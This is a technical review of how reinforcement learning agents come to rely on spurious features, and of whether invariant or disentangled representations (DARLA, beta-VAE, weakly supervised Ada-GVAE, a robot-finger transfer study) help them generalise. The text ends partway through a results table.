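# Invariant and disentangled representations as a remedy for spurious features in reinforcement learning

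## Why a policy comes to rely on irrelevant features, and what a better representation would do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. An agent can become very good at this and still fail when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of a wall.

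One proposed remedy is to change the representation, the list of numbers that the agent's neural network condenses each observation into before choosing an action. An invariant representation stays the same when only irrelevant things change. A disentangled representation encodes each property of the scene in separate numbers, so the rest of the network can ignore the irrelevant ones.

### How training selects features

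A reinforcement learning task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return is the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. An agent that works from images receives an observation o instead of the state itself. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which an encoder f turns the observation into a short vector z = f(o) and a policy π turns z into an action.

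Many algorithms train both parts together by following the policy gradient, which Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, writes as

∇J = E[ (∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)) · Q(s,a) ]

Here J is the expected return, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Each update makes actions that led to high returns more likely. The formula does not account for why a feature of the observation coincided with a high return, so the policy can come to rely on any feature that predicts the right action. Suau also notes that networks learn to ignore variables they do not need to estimate returns and choose actions. If an irrelevant feature is enough for both, the network may ignore the relevant one.

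*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that should pick up oranges and avoid apples. During training, oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red rooms; afterwards the pairing flips. Suppose the agent gets +1 for picking up an orange, −1 for picking up an apple and 0 for walking past, and both kinds of room are equally common. The agent would then earn the following average reward per room under three simple rules.

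| Rule | In training | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up whatever is in a blue room | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pick up oranges | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pick up only an orange in a blue room | +0.5 | 0 |

During training, the three rules produce the same action in every room, so no algorithm can tell them apart by reward. After the swap, following "go for blue" brings a penalty equal to its former reward. Higgins and colleagues expect an ordinary agent to learn something like the last rule, because "orange in blue" and "apple in red" are the only categories it needs. A few exceptions in the training data do not help much. If one room in a hundred breaks the pattern, the colour rule averages a reward of 0.49 per room against 0.50 for the fruit rule, a difference that trial-and-error learning can easily miss.

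When two features predict reward equally well, which one the agent relies on depends on what the network learns easily and what it learned earlier. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this in small mazes. Agents learned from images to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, so either property alone was enough to find the goal. Each agent was then placed in mazes with two objects to see which it reached first, over 276 pairs and 100 episodes per pair. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Agents that had first trained on another goal also kept some of their old preferences.

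An agent's own behaviour can produce misleading correlations, even when the designer has been careful. Suau shows this in a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent is rewarded for reaching the door only if it has the key. Every training episode starts near the key, so a competent agent always has the key by the time it is halfway to the door, and from there it needs to know only its position. If the same agent starts beside the door without the key, it walks straight to the door and gets no reward. In three small environments, Suau found that changing the learning rule reduced the problem. Agents trained on the *advantage*, which is Q(s,a) minus the average value of the state, coped with unfamiliar starting points, but agents trained on Q alone did not. The learning rule can therefore change which variables a network uses, even without a special objective for the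 representation.

Physical robots have the same weakness. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned from human demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf. It had to pull sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. When tested against the background associated with the sideways pull, the robot succeeded in 44% of attempts, often pulling sideways and dropping the upper book. Success rose to 84% after a method named Cupid identified the responsible demonstrations and rebalanced the data. The training involved no reward, and the remedy didn't require a new kind of representation. This result is a useful benchmark for more elaborate remedies, because collecting or reweighting data to remove the correlation may be enough where that is possible.

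### Independent noise and misleading correlation

Papers on this subject often treat two different problems as one. A video playing behind a robot changes the observation at every step but is unrelated to what the robot should do. The room colour in the fruit example has no effect on reward either, but it predicts reward perfectly during training. Both are nuisance factors, which change the observation without affecting the reward or whatever determines it, but only the room colour is also a spurious feature.

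The video makes learning harder because the encoder has to map thousands of different images to the same useful content. An unfamiliar video may also push the representation to values the policy has never received. But a policy gains nothing by relying on the video, and varied footage during training discourages accidental reliance, whereas adding more blue rooms with oranges would never discourage the colour rule.

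The formal definition of a nuisance covers the video but not the room colour. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a variable n a nuisance for a task y if it affects the data but has zero mutual information with the task, I(y;n) = 0. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. In training, the room colour completely reveals the fruit, so their mutual information is one bit. A method that removes whatever is statistically unrelated to the task therefore need not remove the room colour. Dunion and colleagues raise this objection against several methods for ignoring distractors such as background colour, which they say do not account for correlations between features or stop the encoder from storing spurious ones.

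It also matters what changes at test time. The fruit agent might meet a green room, which is a new value of a familiar factor, or an orange in a red room, which is a new combination of familiar values. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, name these cases diversity shift and correlation shift and give each a measure between 0 and 1:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over feature values that occur in only one of the two data sets

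D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over feature values that occur in both

Here p describes the training data, q the test data, y the right answer, and z the features that do not determine it. In the fruit example, z is the room colour and y is the fruit. Swapping the rooms leaves blue and red equally common, so D_div is 0. Blue rooms always had oranges in training but always have apples in the test, and the reverse is true of red rooms, so D_cor is 1, the maximum. If all the test rooms were green and the two fruits were equally common, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

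Success on one shift is weak evidence of success on the other. Ye and colleagues compared 15 algorithms designed for changed test data with ordinary training on seven image-classification data sets. Most of the specialised algorithms beat ordinary training on at most one of the two shifts, and on the diversity-shift sets the best average was 71.1%, against 70.5% for ordinary training. These results are for classifiers and may not hold for agents, but the distinction applies to both. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a simulated world where, in training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or the reverse. Testing with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because the combination is new. Testing with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation. In their zero-shot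 setting, the agent gets no further training in the changed world. They also doubt that any method can improve generalisation in every setting, since a gain in one may reduce performance in another.

### What an ideal encoder would return

Defining a good encoder requires a model of how observations arise. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) introduced the Block MDP for this purpose in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. A small number of hidden states drive the environment, and each can produce many different observations. The key assumption is that no two hidden states ever produce the same observation, so a perfect decoder from observation to hidden state exists. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent with a good decoder faces an ordinary problem with as many states as there are hidden states, however many distinct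 images the camera can produce. The assumption is strong. If a pillar hides the fruit, a single image no longer determines the state, and the model does not apply.

A Block MDP does not separate what matters from what does not: a decoder for the fruit world would return both the fruit and the room colour. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, added that separation in the Exogenous Block MDP. Their example is an agent walking beside a pond. The hidden state has two parts, s and ξ. The part s holds the agent's position, and ξ holds the ducks, the ripples and the changing light. The two parts move independently:

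p(s', ξ' | s, ξ, a) = p(s'|s,a) p(ξ'|ξ)

The action appears only in the first factor, so the agent's actions don't affect the ducks. That factor also doesn't include ξ, so the ducks don't affect the agent. The ducks may still follow patterns over time, unlike camera noise that is independent from frame to frame. The reward depends only on s and the action.

The ideal encoder for such a world returns only s. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) calls this the oracle encoder and says that a learned encoder achieves perfect denoising if it groups observations just as the oracle does. Such an encoder must give two observations the same representation if they share the same s, and different representations if they don't. The second requirement rules out the trivial solution of mapping every observation to one point. With 20 positions on the path and 1,000 arrangements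 of ducks, the oracle encoder reduces the number of states an agent has to learn about from 20,000 to 20.

Whether the fruit world fits this model depends on the definition. Efroni and colleagues require the starting distribution to factorise as well, μ(s,ξ) = μ(s)μ(ξ). The training rooms violate this, because an orange in a blue room has probability ½, while the product of the separate probabilities is ¼. Luo and colleagues state only the condition on transitions, which the fruit world can satisfy, since a wall keeps its colour whatever the agent does. Under either definition, the oracle encoder exists and returns the fruit. But the training data cannot distinguish it from an encoder that returns only the room colour, because both group the training observations in exactly the same way.

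Researchers also differ over what belongs in s. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam et al., 2022) includes everything the agent can control and everything that affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. A box that the arm can push but that never earns any reward would therefore stay in s. A representation built with a bisimulation metric, which compares states by their rewards and their futures, would leave it out.

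### Discarding the room colour, or storing it separately

An invariant encoder maps "orange in a blue room" and "orange in a red room" to the same vector. Achille and Soatto write this condition as I(z;n) = 0, meaning that the representation z contains no information about the nuisance n. They pair it with sufficiency, I(z;y) = I(x;y), meaning that z keeps all the information the observation x contains about the task y. In the fruit world, an invariant and sufficient representation encodes only the kind of fruit.

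A disentangled encoder returns the kind of fruit and the colour of the room as separate coordinates. Higgins and colleagues define a disentangled representation as one in which a single unit, or a group of units, responds to one factor of variation and is unaffected by the others. When the room turns from blue to red, only the colour coordinate changes. Beyond this, *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that researchers disagree on what counts as a factor and on whether a factor should occupy one dimension or several. Achille and Soatto call a representation disentangled if its coordinates are statistically independent. This criterion fails on the fruit data because fruit and colour always go together in training. The coordinates of the correct representation therefore share one bit of information, and pressure to make them independent discourages an encoder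 from separating them. Dunion and colleagues describe the same failure for an object whose colour is correlated with its size.

A policy can rely on an irrelevant feature even when its representation is perfectly disentangled. Suppose the representation encodes the fruit as f = +1 for an orange and −1 for an apple, and the room as r = +1 for blue and −1 for red. A simple policy favours picking up the fruit when w₁f + w₂r is positive. In training r always equals f, so the policy's behaviour depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. After the swap r equals −f, and the behaviour depends on the difference w₁ − w₂. If both weights start at zero, gradient training gives them identical updates, so the difference stays at zero and the policy has no preference after the swap. If the encoder instead expresses the room colour on a scale c times as large, the score after the swap is proportional to (1 − c²)f,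 so for any c above 1 the policy follows the room and picks up apples. This resembles the result in the mazes of Brown and Young, where the more prominent feature determined behaviour.

Higgins and colleagues correctly argue that a disentangled representation lets the policy learn a decision boundary that ignores the room, which an entangled representation may not allow. But the policy can earn reward in the training rooms without learning that boundary, so a disentangled encoder also needs a scale that favours the fruit, a few exceptions in the data, or a preference for policies that use few inputs. An invariant encoder prevents the policy from relying on the room by discarding information about it. If the next task is to find red rooms, the agent will lack the information it needs, whereas a disentangled encoder can serve both tasks unchanged. Invariance also requires knowing or inferring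 which factor to discard.

### A demonstration in which the designer knows the answer

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much is at stake when that knowledge comes for free. They used CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, with a maximum return of 500. Four numbers describe the physical state: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The researchers appended eight more numbers that encoded the best action during training and replaced them with pure noise at test. One agent received all twelve numbers. The other received only the four physical ones. Both learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

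| Version | Inputs | Return in training | Return at test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard pole | all 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Standard pole | 4 physical | 500 | 500 |
| Pole twice as long | all 12 | 460 | 23 |
| Pole twice as long | 4 physical | 487 | 487 |
| Pole three times as heavy | all 12 | 490 | 14 |
| Pole three times as heavy | 4 physical | 346 | 347 |

The agents with the shortcut lost at least 95% of their return in every version. With the heavy pole, the shortcut also raised training return, to 490 against 346 without it, so selecting an agent by training return would have favored the less robust one.

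The other agent was steady because it never received the spurious features, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues say themselves that it ignores them by construction. Its steadiness is therefore no evidence for any method of learning representations. The failures are more informative, because the policy used the shortcuts even though its twelve inputs already kept them separate from the physical variables, each in its own coordinates. A disentangled encoder is supposed to provide that same separation.

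Irrelevant factors in a camera image are mixed into the pixels, so they cannot be deleted like columns in a table. The encoder has to identify them, and because training reward alone may not reveal them, it needs another source of information, such as scenes in which the factors vary freely, several training environments that differ in the right way, or a record of what the agent's actions change.

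## DARLA: learning separate visual factors before learning to act

An agent can learn about irrelevant factors before it receives any reward, from scenes in which those factors vary freely. Higgins and colleagues, then at DeepMind, built DARLA (DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent) on this idea. One network first learns to describe images without being given a task. Its weights then stay fixed while a second network learns to act on the descriptions, so rewards from a biased set of rooms cannot change how the agent encodes what it sees. As far as Higgins and colleagues knew in 2017, nobody had tested empirically whether disentangled representations help reinforcement learning.

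### The β-VAE objective

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate of the code. Training then draws zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε, where ε is random Gaussian noise, and passes the result to the decoder. DARLA uses a variant that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced in *β-VAE* (2017). It maximises

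L = E[ log p(x|z) ] − β · D_KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder assigns to image x, and E averages over codes drawn from it. The decoder gives p(x|z), the probability of the image given a code. The prior p(z) is a standard Gaussian in every coordinate. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(z|x) from the prior, and β sets the weight of this penalty. An ordinary VAE has β = 1.

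Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, write the divergence out as

D_KL = ½ Σᵢ ( μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1 )

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information about the image. A coordinate that places an image at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of about 2.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), which is multiplied by β. With β = 1, using that coordinate improves the objective if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 2.3. With β = 175, DARLA's setting for a robot arm, the increase has to exceed 400. A large β therefore leaves only a few coordinates in use.

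In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offer a hypothesis for why limited capacity should separate the factors. They treat each coordinate as a noisy channel. When capacity is small, it is best used for the information that most improves the reconstructed picture. They gave a simplified model the true factors of small white shapes on a black background and raised its capacity in steps. At 3.1 nats only the position of the shape came through. Size followed by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The best precision therefore differs between factors. Because a VAE's encoder has a diagonal covariance matrix, it can set its noise only coordinate by coordinate, so the most efficient arrangement is to give each factor its own coordinate. The model received the factors ready-made, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the order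 in which information enters the code than for the claim that an encoder will find the factors unaided.

The original β-VAE paper gives more direct evidence, using 737,280 generated images of hearts, ovals and squares in every combination of position, size and rotation. It scored a code by holding one factor fixed across pairs of images, varying the rest, and using a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from the average difference between the two images' codes. The β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2%, against 61.6% for an ordinary VAE and 84.9% for principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variance. Raising β too far mixes the factors again, because it leaves the code with fewer usable coordinates than factors, so some coordinates have to represent several factors. β therefore needs tuning, and the paper proposes doing this either with some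 labelled data or by looking at the images.

### Vanishing objects, and training in three stages

A large β makes reconstructed images blurry, and factors that alter few pixels may disappear from the code altogether. Higgins and colleagues found this in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game world that the agent views in first person. When β was high enough to separate the factors, the β-VAE no longer reconstructed the objects in the room, so a policy that has to tell hats from cans could not use its code.

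Their fix was to measure the error differently. They first trained a denoising autoencoder, which receives a frame with a random rectangle blacked out and learns to restore the original. They then froze it and passed both the real frame x and the β-VAE's rebuilt frame x̂ through its layers, a function they call J. The distance between the two sets of features replaced the pixel error:

L = −E[ ‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖² ] − β · D_KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

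With this target, the code retained information about the objects. The change also means that β no longer has its usual meaning, because the objective is no longer a bound on the probability of the data and β = 1 no longer gives an ordinary VAE. In DeepMind Lab, the disentangled encoder used β = 1 and the entangled encoder, included for comparison, used β = 0.1. For the robot arm, where pixels worked well enough as the target, the disentangled encoder used β = 175 and the entangled one used β = 1.

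DARLA has three stages: learning to see, learning to act, and transfer. In the DeepMind Lab experiment, an encoder first learned from frames collected by an agent that only avoided walls. The encoder was then frozen, and a policy learned to collect objects using its output. Cans and balloons gave +1, hats and cakes gave −1, and episodes lasted up to 60 seconds. During this training, hats and cans always appeared together and only in green rooms, while cakes and balloons appeared together in green or pink rooms. The transfer test placed hats and cans in a pink room, with no further training.

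This is an easier test than swapping the rooms of the oranges and apples. Each room held as many good objects as bad ones, so wall colour alone never predicted reward. The risk was that the policy would learn "can in a green room" as a single unit and fail to recognise the can elsewhere. The test is a correlation shift because familiar objects and a familiar colour appear in a new combination, but no cue predicts the opposite of what it predicted in training.

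The second task used a Jaco robot arm with nine joints, which had to bring its hand close to an object. The encoder trained on 4 million simulated frames. The policy then trained in simulation, where it could earn a reward of up to 1 on each of 150 steps. One transfer test stayed in simulation, with held-out object colours and with camera positions that overlapped little with the earlier ones, so it tested new values of familiar factors. The other test ran the policy on a real arm. Camera positions and colours came from the same ranges as in training, but the real scene had shadows, reflections and several light sources that the simulator lacked.

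### What transferred, and against which comparison

The baseline agents learned encoder and policy together from reward. Two further agents followed DARLA's pipeline with a different frozen encoder, either the entangled β-VAE or a denoising autoencoder. A last version started from DARLA's encoder but let the policy's training go on adjusting it. In DeepMind Lab the researchers repeated the comparison with three learning algorithms. DQN learns the values of actions from stored experience, A3C updates a policy from many copies of the game running in parallel, and Episodic Control (EC) looks up which action led to high returns in the most similar past situations. The arm used A3C only. These are the average rewards per episode in the transfer tests:

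| Agent | Lab, DQN | Lab, A3C | Lab, EC | Arm, simulation | Arm, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1.86 | 5.32 | −0.41 | 97.64 | 94.56 |
| Entangled encoder | 3.45 | 15.66 | 5.69 | 84.77 | 59.99 |
| Denoising encoder | 7.83 | 6.74 | 5.59 | 85.15 | 100.72 |
| DARLA | 10.25 | 19.70 | 11.41 | 100.85 | 108.20 |
| DARLA, encoder fine-tuned | 13.36 | 1.40 | – | 86.59 | 99.25 |

Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of 270% over the baseline agents. This figure is the A3C result in DeepMind Lab, where reward rose from 5.32 to 19.70. On the arm, the same comparison gives much smaller improvements of 3% in simulation and 14% in reality.

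The baseline agents also never saw the frames from the first stage, so part of their deficit may come from having less data. The entangled and denoising encoders did see them. DARLA earned more than the better of those two in every column: 31% more with DQN, 26% more with A3C, twice as much with EC, 18% more on the simulated arm and 7% more on the real one. These gains are smaller, but they show that the kind of encoder mattered and not just the extra images. UNREAL, an A3C agent with additional unsupervised training tasks, scored only 4.13 in DeepMind Lab, below plain A3C.

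It is harder to say whether separating the factors produced the gain, because raising β also shrinks the code. DARLA's encoder used 8 of its 32 coordinates for the arm and 20 in DeepMind Lab, while the entangled and denoising encoders used all 32. The smaller code could itself explain the gain, since an encoder with no room for incidental detail cannot pass that detail to the policy. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless find it surprising that the encoder with less information did better. A fairer test would compare a separated code with a mixed one of equal capacity, but the table has no such pair.

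The paper's other argument for disentanglement is a correlation between an encoder's disentanglement score and the transfer reward of an EC agent using it in DeepMind Lab. Across encoders trained with various values of β, the correlation was 0.6, so the score accounted for about 36% of the variation in reward. But the score came from training a linear classifier to identify the room and the object in some combinations, then testing it on combinations that were not in its training data. This is nearly the transfer task without the actions, so some correlation would be likely even if separate coordinates were not the reason that a code worked on new combinations. A later study of 240 encoders, covered in the next section, tested the question more broadly.

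Fine-tuning gave mixed results, which the paper does not explain. With A3C in DeepMind Lab, letting reward adjust the encoder cut the transfer score from 19.70 to 1.40, below the baseline. This fits the idea that reward from the training rooms damages a good representation. With DQN, however, fine-tuning raised the score from 10.25 to 13.36, the best DQN result in the table. Freezing the encoder therefore protects transfer with some algorithms but may be unnecessary with others. There is no simple rule for which algorithms need it, since in Suau's corridor agents trained on the advantage, as A3C is, were robust and those trained on Q failed. Freezing also lowered performance in the original rooms, where DARLA's final reward was about 20% below that of agents that could adjust their encoders.

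### Every object in every room

For the first stage, Higgins and colleagues chose pretraining scenes in which every type of object appeared in every type of room, and a designer may not have such scenes elsewhere. The policy had never encountered the hat-and-can pair in a pink room, but the encoder had already seen each type of object in pink rooms. The researchers also made the arm reach for imaginary objects at random places, so that its position revealed nothing about the position of the real object. They explain that the encoder needs scenes without extraneous correlations to learn that the factors are independent.

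DARLA's designers knew which factors mattered and removed the correlation between room and object before training the encoder, so DARLA did not discover from biased data that the two are separate. The method adds a way to learn from scenes without this correlation and without rewards, which is useful when images are much easier to get than practice at the task.

Without this care, the β-VAE would have the same trouble with the fruit rooms as other methods that push for independent coordinates. Once one coordinate encoded the fruit, and therefore its colour, a second coordinate for colour would increase the divergence without improving the reconstruction. A later section covers methods that try to learn separate factors from correlated data, which need a different objective.

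### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the question

Even with perfectly balanced scenes, a method may not find the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can find the true factors of arbitrary data from unlabelled observations alone. Their theorem states that if a code z has two or more independent coordinates, so that its density is a product, p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ), then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

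The simplest case is a rotation. Let z₁ be the size of an object and z₂ the brightness of the room, both independent standard Gaussians, and turn the code by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new coordinate has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. The pair (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) therefore has the same round, bell-shaped distribution as (z₁, z₂). Yet if the room brightens by one unit and the object stays the same, both new coordinates rise by 0.71. A decoder that first rotates the code back by 45 degrees will produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies. We therefore cannot tell from the images, however many we have, whether the real factors are "size" and "brightness" or the two mixtures. The rotation argument needs a round distribution, but the theorem also covers others,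 such as uniform ones, using more complicated functions instead of the rotation.

Locatello and colleagues then tested methods in practice by training 12,600 models. These covered six variants of the VAE, including the β-VAE, on seven image data sets, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

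That matters more because quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that had worked on one data set also didn't transfer well to others. When the researchers chose a setting by its score and tried it with a new seed, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials with the same data set and score, but in only 59.3% with a different data set and 54.9% when both differed.

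They also tested whether disentanglement has a practical benefit. For each model they trained a classifier to recover the factors from the code, and divided its accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Better disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. They list DARLA among earlier successes that may or may not have been due to disentanglement, which they consider unclear. They also advise some caution about their own negative result, because few of their models were well disentangled. That result concerns classification on familiar data, whereas DARLA's claim is about acting in changed surroundings.

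The theorem does not contradict DARLA's measured rewards, because a policy can transfer well with an imperfectly separated code and the theorem concerns arbitrary data, not DeepMind Lab in particular. It does rule out a guarantee that the same method will separate the factors of another world, however many frames the encoder sees. Showing every object in every room would not provide that guarantee, since the theorem already assumes independent factors. If DARLA's encoder separated the factors correctly, something other than the frames must have favoured that separation.

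DARLA's visual model was trained without labels, but choosing β in DeepMind Lab used human judgement about what the factors were. Higgins and colleagues grouped their trained models by how many coordinates carried information, then varied one coordinate at a time and looked at whether a single recognisable property changed in the reconstructed image. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable unsupervised substitute for this step.

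### Inductive bias and weak supervision

The other part was the design of the network. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up to the impossibility proof, concedes that some models may naturally settle on the true factors of structured data. Rolínek and colleagues identified one such preference in the VAE. Rotating the code does not change the VAE's idealised objective, as the theorem would suggest, but the diagonal noise of the actual encoder removes this symmetry.

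A linear example shows how training can favor a code that keeps the factors separate. Suppose the first factor moves the image three times as strongly as the second, with unit noise in the image and β = 1. The best encoder then has the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance) I + WᵀW, where W is the decoder's matrix. When the code's axes match the factors, this matrix is diagonal, with entries 10 and 2, so a diagonal encoder can match it exactly. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the diagonal entries are both 6 and the off-diagonal entry is 4, up to sign. A diagonal encoder can't represent the off-diagonal entry, which adds ½ log(36/20), or about 0.29 nats per image, to the loss, so training favors the unmixed code. If both factors moved the image equally strongly, the off-diagonal entry would be zero and the mixed code would be just as good.

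Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, extends this reasoning to nonlinear decoders. Allen calls a code disentangled if and only if different coordinates move the image in perpendicular directions and the strength of each coordinate's effect does not depend on the others. Diagonal noise encourages both conditions on average but doesn't enforce them at every point. The factors in this account are the statistically independent components of the images. They match what a designer calls "room" and "object" only if those two vary independently and affect the image in suitably different ways, so the match depends on the choice of scenes.

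Weak supervision adds information about how images relate, without naming the factors in them. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and others give the learner pairs of images that share some factors and differ in the rest. The paper proves that such pairs can identify the factors under weak assumptions, and describes a setting in which the learner does not know which factors changed, or how many. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) instead describes the same method as requiring the learner to know how many factors changed in each pair. Weak supervision can also come from labels for only some factors, or from rankings of two images by one property. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), Shu, Chen and colleagues worked out when each form guarantees disentanglement.

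An agent seems well placed to collect some such pairs, because two successive frames usually share most of their factors. In DARLA's rooms, successive frames would show the agent's position changing while the wall colour stayed fixed. They would never show the colour changing while the objects stayed the same, because the walls keep their colour for a whole episode. To get that pair, someone would have to repaint the room or match frames from different episodes.

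## The robot-finger study: testing whether disentanglement predicts transfer

DARLA's experiments did not establish whether its gains came from disentanglement or from a smaller code. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021). They trained 240 encoders with codes of equal length, some well disentangled and some not. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on their outputs.

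The agent controls a robot finger with three joints above a bowl-shaped stage that holds a cube. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble et al., 2020) had already introduced a million simulated images of this scene and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real one. Seven factors vary: the three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. These factors are not fully independent, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor.

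Each of the 240 encoders condenses an image into ten numbers. Half are β-VAEs trained on single images, and under the impossibility theorem we have no reason to expect them to find the true factors. The other half were trained with some extra information.

### Learning from pairs of images

The other 120 encoders use Ada-GVAE, the image-pair method from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. In the robot data, each pair differs in exactly one factor. For instance, the cube may change from red to blue while the finger and cube stay in the same place.

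For each coordinate i of the code, the encoder outputs one Gaussian distribution per image. To work out which coordinates hold the change, Ada-GVAE measures how far apart the two are and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distance:

δᵢ = D_KL( q(zᵢ|x₁) ‖ q(zᵢ|x₂) ), τ = ½ ( maxᵢ δᵢ + minᵢ δᵢ )

It treats every coordinate with δᵢ < τ as shared and replaces its two distributions with their average. The decoder then reconstructs both images, and the rest of the objective is the same as in the β-VAE.

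Suppose only the cube's colour differs, and four coordinates have distances of 0.1, 0.3, 1.5 and 4.1. The threshold is 2.1, so the method averages the first three. If the third coordinate holds part of the colour information, averaging erases the difference in that coordinate and the reconstructions get worse. Training therefore pushes the model to encode the colour in the fourth coordinate alone.

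The paper's proof recovers the true factors up to their order and a rescaling of each one. It assumes independent factors, unlimited data, and a fixed, known number of factors that change within each pair. The practical algorithm estimates that number with the threshold. The proof also requires that, when two pairs are drawn at random, each factor must sometimes be the only one that stays the same within both. The robot data do not meet this condition because six of the seven factors stay the same within each pair, so any two pairs have at least five such factors in common.

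Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 models, and only those with weak supervision became highly disentangled. Of the weakly supervised models, 29% scored above 0.99 on DCI, a measure that approaches 1 when each coordinate helps predict only one factor. A simulator can easily supply the pairs that weak supervision requires, but on a real robot someone would have to swap the cube without moving anything else.

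### From familiar colours to the real robot

Each policy receives the encoder's ten numbers along with the true joint angles and velocities, so the encoder only has to supply the cube's position and rotation. In the reaching task the finger must touch the cube, and in the pushing task it must move the cube to a goal. The policies learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that maximises return while keeping actions varied. Träuble and colleagues trained 20 reaching policies for each encoder and 10 pushing policies for each of 96 encoders, then repeated the training with a penalty on the policy's weights.

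The cube can have twelve colours. The encoders trained on eight of them and the policies on four of those eight, with a new random choice in every episode. After training, the researchers tested the policies on:

- the four colours from policy training;
- the four colours that only the encoder had trained on;
- the four colours that were new to the encoder as well;
- a sphere in place of the cube, in each of these three sets of colours;
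- the real robot, with no further training.

All the reaching policies came close to a perfect score in training, and almost all the pushing policies learned their task satisfactorily. The reaching policies also did surprisingly well with the sphere. When the sphere had a familiar colour, every policy tested brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. When the colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70% still did.

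### Which encoders transferred

Träuble and colleagues ranked the encoders by several properties and compared each ranking with the policies' rewards. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the results for fully trained reaching policies with the weight penalty.

| Property of the encoder | Training colours | Colours new to the policy | Colours new to the encoder |
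| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disentanglement (DCI) | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| VAE objective (a bound on the images' log-probability) | 0.32 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Factor prediction, familiar colours | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| Factor prediction, colours new to the predictor | 0.30 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
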